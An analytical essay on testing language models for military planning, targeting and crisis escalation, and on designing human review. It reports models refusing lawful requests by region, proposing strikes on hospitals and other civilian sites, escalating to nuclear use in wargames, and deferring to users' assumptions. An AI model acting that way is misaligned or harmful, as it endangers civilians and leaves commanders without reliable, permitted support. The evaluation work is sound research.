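Some outputs may have no right answer to compare with. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College essay, accepts reliability as the standard for a classifier that identifies enemy vehicles. An operator may be unsure of an identification at the time, but someone can in principle check it and retrain the model if it was wrong. But the truth of plans, predictions and assessments of enemy intent cannot be known in advance and "may remain contestable even after the fact". A plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed despite faulty reasoning.

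Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. For mysteries, he would judge the whole system of people and machines by how well it fits its surroundings. Commanders would ask whether the system presents the relevant information clearly, whether its explanations are plausible and suited to the context, and whether it revises them in response to feedback.

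Weather forecasters can show over many days that they are well calibrated, even though nobody can check a single forecast of 70 percent. A staff could score a language model in the same way by replacing "the enemy intends to attack" with predictions such as "an enemy brigade will cross the river by Friday" and writing down in advance what would count as a crossing.

This reply works for many forecasts of enemy action, so Pfaff's category of unverifiable outputs is too broad. In practice, though, a war may not supply enough similar cases. With 100 forecasts at 70 percent, chance alone can move the share that come true by about 9 percentage points either way, and with 20 forecasts by about 20. The enemy also adapts, so a good record from spring may not hold in autumn.

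The third limit is that military forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, change what happens. Suppose a model gives an 80 percent chance of attack on 100 occasions, and the enemy, if left alone, would have attacked on 80 of them. The commander reinforces the line each time and deters half of those attacks, so only 40 take place and the model looks badly overconfident although its forecasts were sound. A tester would have to score forecasts that assume friendly forces do nothing, and leave out every case where they acted.

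Pfaff's argument is much stronger for the choice between plans, because nobody learns how the rejected plan would have gone. Scoring many recommendations does not fix this, because the rejected plan's outcome is missing in every case. A simulation can run both plans, but its results are only as reliable as its assumptions about the enemy. The choice also involves value judgments, such as how to weigh a day's delay against soldiers' lives, which no record of outcomes can settle.

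However, fit is a weaker standard than Pfaff suggests if commanders use it alone. Language models are very good at writing plausible explanations, so plausibility is a poor test of them. His proposal also depends on feedback that shows when the system has drifted from reality, which requires the system to make some predictions that events can contradict. Pfaff compares the trust he has in mind to that of a predator, which does not have to catch everything it chases. Errors in targeting are more serious than a missed meal, because a force that misjudges a building may kill the people inside.

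Most plans contain some claims that can be checked and some that can't, and staff can treat them separately. "The bridge will carry a 60-tonne tank" and "the convoy will arrive within six hours" can be checked, so staff can give each one a confidence based on the model's record with similar claims. "This is the best plan" can't be checked, so a confidence of 85 percent in it would not be based on any such record.

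## Testing language models on military planning and targeting

Testers can't mark a plan right or wrong as they would a vehicle label, so they need another way to judge a language model's planning. They have used exam questions based on military rules, checklists written by experienced planners, simulated wars, and comparisons with officers' plans for the same problem. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

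*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 mostly older models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. Language models wrote the questions from passages of US doctrine, and people checked them. One question is about what limits an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the attacker must take feasible precautions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did best, with 95.4 percent, while guessing among three options would give about 33 percent. A high score shows that a model can recognise a rule when the question points to it, but not that it would apply the rule when a staff officer asks for a strike plan without giving it options to choose from.

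### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared planning software with people in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. The task in DASH-2, held in July 2025, was to match an aircraft and a weapon to each target. Six companies and one military team watched battle managers at work and had two weeks to build tools for them. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that people using traditional methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, 400 times as fast per plan. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy "on par with human performance".

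Some of the plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software might, for example, propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. Such errors are harder to catch than absurd ones because the reviewer has to know how the weapon's sensor works.

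The two accounts are compatible, since people make mistakes too. The Department of War also mentions a case in which one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent, though the higher figure is an estimate. If 70 percent of 6,000 solutions are valid, about 1,800 are not, and an officer checking one solution a minute would need 100 hours to check them all. Showing only the three best solutions to each of the 20 problems would cut that to an hour, but the software's ranking would then have to be reliable too.

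DASH-3, held in September 2025, used more varied problems and included operators from Canada and Britain. The official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the options people produced.

| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match aircraft and weapons to targets | Devise courses of action for problems such as an airstrike or a drifting ship |
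| Software teams | 7 | 7 |
| Published sample size | About 20 problems | None |
| People's time | 16 minutes for 3 plans | About 19 minutes |
| Software's time | About 8 seconds for 10 plans | Under 1 minute |
| Quality | Software "on par" with people; 70% valid in one case | Best software 97% viable, people 48% |
| Who judged viability | Not stated | The Air Force |
| Language models used | Not stated | Not stated |

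The people in DASH-3 worked under unusual handicaps, several of which Colonel John Ohlund, the project's director, describes in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, put them under stress, and replaced their usual classified networks and data with unclassified approximations. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the best software retained but people forgot under pressure. The company with the 97 percent score had also reworked all the spreadsheets and text into a form its software could use. Experienced planners with familiar tools might have done much better than 48 percent, although a real crisis can also bring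 unfamiliar problems and little time.

The 97 percent is also the top score among the tools tested, and choosing the top scorer after the test makes a tool look better than it is. If seven tools each produce viable plans 90 percent of the time, and judges mark 30 plans from each, the best tool will score at least 29 out of 30, or 97 percent, by chance about three times in four. The Air Force has not published the number of plans behind its percentages, so it is unclear how much of the lead could be luck. The gap between 97 and 48 percent is probably too large to be only luck, but the software's advantage may come from the conditions of the test.

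The results also show little about language models in particular. Ohlund warned that language models that don't know military jargon can produce false outputs, which suggests that some tools used them, but he said his team had observed no such outputs in DASH-3. However, a rate of 6,000 solutions in an hour, or one every 0.6 seconds, looks more like a conventional program searching through combinations of aircraft and weapons. A program that fails to account for clouds because its developers gave it no rule about weather has a different fault from a language model that invents a weather report.

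Weather got little attention in DASH-3 because the simulation could not fully include it, so staff manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. The experiment therefore could not show whether developers had fixed the kind of error Claude described. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that devising courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

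### Mission analysis graded by checklist

A workable plan can still address the wrong problem. Before US staffs propose courses of action, they carry out a mission analysis to work out their tasks, limits, assumptions and risks, and what the commander still needs to know. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) tested 20 language models on this step, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

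Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents. The documents include unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures. The model being tested reads them and writes a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another language model grades the brief against a checklist, without seeing the documents. The ten checklists contain 1,257 pass-or-fail items in total, such as whether the brief keeps the protection of civilians separate from planning for regime change.

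Most items are worth 2, 5 or 9 points, depending on their importance. About 12 percent of the items describe specific mistakes, and a brief loses 5 or 9 points for each one it makes. The score is the points earned minus the points lost, divided by the maximum possible points. For example, a brief that earns 60 out of 100 possible points and makes one nine-point mistake scores 0.51.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Across the main test, models got 58 percent right when the answer was in a single document, 49 percent when they had to combine several facts, and 33 percent when they had to make a judgement that no document contained. They were weakest at identifying what information the commander would need and which decisions lay ahead.

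At least 60 percent of the failures were omissions, and fewer than 2 percent were clearly incorrect or unsupported statements, but 28 percent were left unclassified. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 wrote only "willing regional partners". The phrase is accurate but doesn't tell an officer which governments to ask for overflight rights.

Models also made three to five of the listed mistakes per brief. In the brief's section on known facts, they made the listed mistake in 44 percent of the cases where it was possible. A typical error was presenting an unconfirmed report as fact. Such an error can carry through the rest of the plan because staff base later steps on these facts.

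The evidence on omissions is stronger than the count of mistakes. Four trained planners checked a sample of the grading. Where a majority of them agreed, the grading model gave the same answer on 78 percent of items. For the most serious mistakes, agreement was only 64 percent, partly because the wording confused graders about what counted as a pass. The length limit caused some of the omissions, since GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.08 without it.

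The 62 percent shows that a commander should not assume a fluent brief is complete. It is not evidence that the best model does worse than a human staff, who would also miss items on a long checklist. No people wrote briefs for comparison, because a planning team would need a week or more for each.

### Strikes on civilians in simulated wars

War involves many decisions made in response to one another, which grading a single document against a checklist does not test. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) therefore used a simulated air war to test language models. In each run, one model controlled all six fictional nations for 14 turns. Each nation could choose up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30, half of which were strikes. Five strikes were on military targets, and five were on dual-use targets, such as power plants and bridges, which serve both civilians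 and armed forces. The other five were on civilian targets: a hospital, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a residential city and a commercial airport.

Drinkall did 30 runs each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, and counted the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets in each run. He estimated the civilian deaths from each of these strikes by averaging the deaths in three similar attacks from the past decade, which gave 10 for a power plant and 210 for a hospital. A model that chose nine strikes on power plants and one on a hospital would have a mean of (9 × 10 + 210) / 10, or 30 deaths per strike, and a maximum of 210.

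| | Gemini-2.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with any civilian strike | 17% | About 33% | 67% |
| Civilian strikes per run (95% interval) | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 14.8 | 16.8 | 17.4 |
| Mean expected deaths per dual-use or civilian strike, turns 1–4 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 23.3 | 22.0 | 37.4 |

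Every model attacked civilian targets in some runs, which would break the most basic rule of targeting if a commander approved the strikes. GPT-4o did so in about a third of its runs, although it tied for first on Johns and colleagues' multiple-choice test. Evidently, a model can answer questions about the rule correctly and still not follow it when choosing targets.

However, these rates are low compared with the number of choices. Six nations taking three actions on each of 14 turns can take up to 252 actions per run. Random selection would produce about 42 civilian strikes, so LLaMA-3.1 chose them about one-twelfth as often as random selection would. The models avoided most unlawful strikes, but not reliably enough for a staff to stop checking their choices.

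Averaged across all models, expected deaths per strike also rose as the simulated wars went on, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test made up of isolated questions cannot detect such a trend.

Some of the differences between models in the table are uncertain. LLaMA-3.1 clearly chose more civilian strikes than Gemini-2.5, but 30 runs are too few to tell whether GPT-4o differs from either. Gemini-2.5 broke the rule in five of its 30 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of about 7 to 34 percent. The three models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes. The region where Drinkall set the war mattered less than the choice of model.

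Drinkall acknowledges that the simulation may have encouraged aggression because half of the available options were strikes. The simulation also had no lawyer to object, no uncertain intelligence and no human players for comparison. The finding that models differ and can choose unlawful targets is therefore more useful than the precise rates.

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for plans in 136 situations based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. Each situation contained at least one legal difficulty, such as human shields or a headquarters next to a protected site. Military lawyers wrote the marking rules, and three language models applied them.

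| Model | Plans that respected the legal limits | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Disproportionate force accounted for 38 percent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites for 27 percent. The large commercial models erred mostly on difficult questions of proportionality. Small models, which can run on a laptop in the field, often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Models that recognised more of the legal limits also broke fewer of them, which suggests that most violations came from overlooking a limit. Refusals were a poor sign of lawfulness, as GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, but a smaller share of the plans it wrote were lawful.

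Three of the nine models, including the top two, also served as judges, so the ranking at the top may be biased. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that judges favoured their own model family by at most 0.03 points on a scale where 1 is perfect. A bias of that size might reorder the leading models but couldn't explain the gap between 92 and 31 percent.

### Escalation and inconsistent advice in a crisis

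Research on whether language models escalate conflicts became prominent in 2024. Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight nations over 14 simulated days, in an experiment that *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes and partly repeats. All five models were prone to sudden escalation, in rare cases to nuclear use. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) compared written advice instead of choices from a menu. After changes to the prompt, one pair of GPT-3.5 Turbo answers had an inconsistency score of 0.15 and another had a score of 0.83. The models in Rivera's experiment and the free-form study are now several generations old.

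Newer models still change their answers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The models had to recommend one of five actions, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising, sometimes added sentences about the stakes, and asked every question five times with the options in random order. This produced about 380,000 answers.

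All five answers agreed on 43 percent of the escalation questions, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This figure makes the models seem less consistent than they are, because a model that gives its usual answer 85 percent of the time will give it five times in a row only about 44 percent of the time. More worryingly, on 24 percent of the questions a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. An officer who asks once would not know that the next answer might differ this much.

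The models' answers also varied by country, with a nuclear option chosen in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser would take them into account. More consistent models were not necessarily more restrained. Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 percent of answers.

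Nuclear use was far more common in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from it. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and Claude in 86 percent. Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95 percent of the games, a figure easily mistaken for the rate of nuclear use. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times, twice because the simulation added random accidents to GPT-5.2's already extreme choices.

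Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. But the samples were small and the two sets of games had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

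Both studies tested GPT-5.2, yet Jensen and colleagues found that every model in their benchmark recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of answers. Payne's games had an opponent, many turns, a winner and a long menu of nuclear actions, while the benchmark consisted of separate questions. The rate of escalation therefore depends on the test as well as the model, and neither study's figure predicts what a model would recommend in a real headquarters.

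Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because changes to a model's prompt and settings can make it escalate less. They repeated Rivera's game with a small Mistral model. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting added fewer than 50 words to the prompt and reduced the average escalation score by 57 percent. Lowering the temperature setting, which makes a model's choice of words less random, reduced the score by up to 48 percent.

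Their result shows that users have some control over escalation, which is useful to anyone configuring such a system, but it does not show that this control is dependable. They tested one small model, with ten runs per setting, and if a few words can halve escalation, other words might increase it. The score also counts any reduction in escalation as an improvement, without measuring whether a nation achieved its aims, so a prompt that made a model recommend surrender to every invader would score very well.

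### Types of error

These studies used different tasks and scores, but their errors fall into a few types that a tester can look for separately.

| Error | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or overstated fact | An unconfirmed report becomes a known fact | Trace each claim to a document |
| Wrong detail in a fluent plan | An infrared weapon in cloudy weather | Check the plan against weapon, weather and fuel data |
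| Omission | Seven named partners become "willing regional partners" | Use a checklist written beforehand |
| Changing answer | A nuclear threat in one run but not in the next | Repeat and reword the question |
| Unlawful proposal | A strike on a hospital | Put protected sites in the scenario |
| Agreement with the user's assumption | A convoy carries whatever the officer suggests | Reverse the assumption |
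| Refusal of a lawful request | A brief that breaks off halfway | Count refusals by subject |

People may not notice that a fluent answer lacks support. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues asked reviewers to rate 240 answers to prompts such as whether an approaching object was a ship and whether to engage it. On a five-point scale, average ratings for plausibility and for offering clear actions were between 3.4 and 4.2, but the average for showing sources, assumptions or reasoning was only 2.4. Reviewers often disagreed, especially about how well the answers were explained. They did not look for specific factual errors, so the study does not show how many answers were wrong.

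These tests provide the least evidence on whether models agree with the user's assumptions. Jensen and colleagues came closest to testing this when they added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models. But higher stakes might also change a careful human's advice, so the result doesn't separate deference from reasonable judgement.

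A cleaner test would keep the evidence the same and change only the officer's opinion. For example, a tester could give a model ten reports about a convoy and write in one prompt, "We believe it carries ammunition," and in another, "We believe it carries food." The model's assessment should be the same in both cases because the reports are the same. If it agrees with the officer both times, its agreement is not evidence that the officer is right.

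Refusals are easy to see but can come at a bad time. In the mission-analysis test, a content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs mid-sentence, all in two of the ten crises. Li and colleagues found that all the large commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, even though the violence was similar. A headquarters could test a model successfully on one region and find it unusable in another.

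### Public models and fielded systems

Critics of these tests reasonably object that armed forces do not simply type questions into a public chatbot. A military system may use a retrained model, its own instructions, classified documents and links to other software, and a person reviews what it proposes. Jensen and colleagues accept that such a system may behave differently and needs its own evaluation. The effect of Elbaum and Panter's short addition to the prompt supports the objection, as does the gap between the two rates of nuclear use.

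Military systems often start from the same models the public uses. Claude ran inside Maven until 2026, and Drinkall notes that Scale AI built its Defense Llama by retraining Meta's Llama 3. A weakness in the public model may survive retraining, so finding one is a reason to look for it in the military version. Its developers would have to show that they had removed the weakness.

The differences can also make a fielded system worse than the public one. Li and colleagues compressed small models to reduce the memory they need, as a force might do to run them on a laptop near the front. After compression, the share of Llama-3.2-3B's plans that respected legal limits fell from 31.0 percent to 7.5 percent, so testing only the full model would have overstated how often the compressed one respected those limits.

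Tests of public models are good for finding types of failure and rejecting weak models early, but they cannot establish a military system's error rate. The DASH experiments came closer to real use because military operators worked with purpose-built tools, but the data were unclassified and the weather was simulated. To learn a fielded system's error rate, a force has to test that system with the instructions, documents and links to other software that it will use.

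### How many clean trials are enough

If a force tests its system on 100 planning problems and finds no unlawful proposals, the true error rate may still be well above zero. When the probability of an unlawful proposal is *p* on each problem and the trials are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system with a 3 percent error rate would make no unlawful proposals in 100 trials about 5 percent of the time.

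The usual 95 percent upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is approximately 3/*n*.

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
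| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

The first row uses the exact formula because 3/*n* is too rough for so few trials. It applies to Elbaum and Panter's test of the de-escalation prompt, in which their model took no nuclear action in ten runs. That result is compatible with nuclear action in as many as a quarter of all runs with that prompt.

A tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 times. A system that fails once in 1,000 times on average would still have a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim. Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high for a busy headquarters, because at the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour it would mean an average of one failure every hour.

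The trials must also be independent, and answers about the same scenario are not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in thousands of answers on the benchmark of Jensen and colleagues, but those answers covered only 76 escalation scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the upper bound on how often the model would recommend nuclear use is 3/76, or about 4 percent of such scenarios.

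A common approximation adjusts for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of answers per scenario and *r* is the correlation between them. With 300 scenarios, ten answers to each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 answers provide about as much information as 545 independent trials. The upper bound is then about 0.55 percent, more than five times the target. New scenarios therefore add more information than repeated questions, though testers still need some repeats to see whether the answers change.

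Marking the answers is also slow. If a specialist needs ten minutes for each plan, 3,000 plans take 500 hours. A language model can mark them faster but will miss some failures. If it catches only 80 percent of them, the tester needs 3,750 plans without a recorded failure instead of 3,000. If the language model tends to miss the errors that the tested system makes, as a related model might, extra trials will not reveal them.

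Testers can run fewer trials if they make a narrower claim. For example, a force could program the software to block strikes on any site on its no-strike list, then test whether the block works, instead of trying to show that the language model never proposes such a strike. The block protects only listed sites, so the force would still need to test how the model handles a hospital missing from the list.

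## Designing human review that catches errors

A force needs to know the error rate of the software and its human reviewer together. The reviewer checks each proposal before the commander decides, and may catch a bad one, miss it, or reject a good one, so testing the software alone can't show how many wrong targets a headquarters will approve. Testers can measure the combined rate by giving a staff targets whose true nature the testers know, letting the staff work as usual, and counting the wrong approvals and rejections.

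### What review adds in a worked example

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day and 100 of them are wrong. An outdated record causes 40 of the errors, for instance by still listing a building as a barracks when families now live there. Reviewers check proposals against the same record, so they approve all 40. They catch half of the other 60, so 70 wrong targets pass the review.

Let *E* be the number of wrong proposals, *S* the number that reviewers can't catch because they rely on the same faulty source, and *c* the share of the remaining errors that they catch. Then

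wrong approvals = *S* + (*E* − *S*) × (1 − *c*)

which is 40 + 60 × 0.5, or 70. The table shows how different improvements would change the result.

| Review | Caught among the 60 | Caught among the 40 | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Reviewers catch three-quarters of the 60 | 45 | 0 | 55 |
| Reviewers catch all of the 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| New images expose half of the outdated entries | 30 | 20 | 50 |
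| Three-quarters of the 60, plus new images | 45 | 20 | 35 |

Even perfectly attentive reviewers would approve 40 wrong targets a day if they had only the old record. To match the benefit of the new images just by paying closer attention, reviewers would have to raise their catch rate on the other errors from 50 to 83 percent.

If the reviewers approve all 900 correct targets, they approve 970 in total, so review raises precision from 90 to about 93 percent. A commander who hears that a person checked every target might assume a much larger improvement. A high rejection rate also doesn't prove that the review is careful. A staff that rejected one proposal in ten at random would stop 10 wrong targets and 90 correct ones, leaving precision at 90 percent.

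### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the software gave no warning. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to both accidents, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

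People can also trust software too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Training that only teaches reviewers to distrust software could therefore also cause deaths.

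### Experiments on identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, participants did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

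People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so these rates measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often they erred. People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice.

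In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
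| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, predicted share of rounds where it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer when told the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when told the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The 8.3 and 18.2 percent figures are more useful for designing a review because they measure how often wrong advice misleads people. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures are lower because they also include rounds with correct advice.

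The cadets did better, but the experiment can't show that their training was the reason. They were also much better at recognising the aircraft, and they took the survey three years after the public did. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores and AI background, but the adjustment can't account for every other difference between the groups. Earlier research on pilots and other operators found that experts relied too much on automation about as often as novices did, so a force should test its trained reviewers too.

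Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of rounds in both groups, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. This figure is probably misleading, because the cadets' analysis seems to include rounds where the advice agreed with their first answer. It covers 516 rounds, almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which cadets received AI advice. If the advice was right in half of them, the 229 cases of "aversion" would make up 89 percent of the rounds with good advice. In most of those cases, the cadet had probably been right from the start and had no reason to change their answer.

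The cadets gave more weight to advice from a source they believed had been extensively tested, which is sensible if the tests resemble the conditions of use. In this experiment the advice was right or wrong at random, so the description was no guide to accuracy. A label such as "tested" on a real display could similarly mislead reviewers if conditions have changed since the test.

### Experiments with simulated strikes

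The largest military study found the opposite of automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was especially large when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but more detailed information eliminated it. Explanations also led participants to evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

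This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to software, but it doesn't show how well they catch errors. If reviewers approved 60 percent of proposals from officers and 50 percent from software, whether the proposals were right or wrong, they would be showing less trust in the software without separating good proposals from bad ones. Participants in an experiment also know that researchers are watching, and they haven't already approved 40 other targets that shift. Shereshevsky himself calls for caution because this is a single study with clear limitations.

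In an Australian experiment, the software's labels made no detectable difference to officer cadets' decisions about whether to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 cadets to protect a patrol with a remotely controlled gun. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and could click on the person in view to shoot. The person might carry a rifle or a camera, for example, and the clip had correct labels, incorrect labels or none. The cadets seemed to rely on what they saw for themselves. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report on the project by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see.

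The study could have missed a modest effect. The cadets made 972 decisions. If each type of label appeared on a third of them and about 80 percent of the decisions were right, chance alone could hide a difference of about 6 percentage points. In the worked example, a change of that size would affect 60 proposals a day.

How easily people could check the advice may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. The Australian cadets could see the rifle or camera, and wrong labels had little effect on them. Participants in the aircraft survey saw a partly hidden aircraft for a few seconds, and they relied more on advice as the task got harder. Someone reviewing a blurred radar image or a database entry is usually in a position more like that of the survey participants.

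### How people judge a language model's answer

Reviewers who read a language model's assessment often have only its text to judge it by. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can tell from that text whether a model is right. The 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the confidence that the researchers had computed from the models' token probabilities.

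The researchers compared the two sets of estimates by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The models' token probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants' estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60. The token probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it didn't reach the participants.

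People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of confidence, but the extra text did not help them recognise wrong answers. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, which is not a meaningful difference.

Participants then answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and 82 percent of their answers matched the model's. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. Being free to overrule the model therefore did not help people who knew little about the subject. The models are old and the participants were members of the public, so an experienced analyst with a map and a second source should do better, but the results are a reason to test that assumption.

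Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* describes a 2026 Wharton study in which people relied on a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The article also reports little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how such tools affect its own users.

### Showing a number, a range, words or nothing

The display can give reviewers the software's confidence in several ways, and the research supports some of them better than others.

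Hiding the software's confidence from reviewers makes sense if nobody has tested the software in current conditions. The Air Force program that reported 90 percent confidence but was right about 25 percent of the time would have been safer if it had not displayed that figure. If the confidence is well calibrated, however, hiding it deprives reviewers of the best guide to where errors are likely, as the low scores of participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study show.

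A model's wording can convey some of its confidence to a reviewer. Steyvers and colleagues had language models write explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and readers adjusted their trust accordingly. The researchers then simulated a system that matched the phrase to the model's computed confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. In those ratings, people's estimates of whether the model was right were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers were no more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't provide a better one. A warning on a targeting display therefore needs to come with an action the reviewer can take, such as ordering another drone pass.

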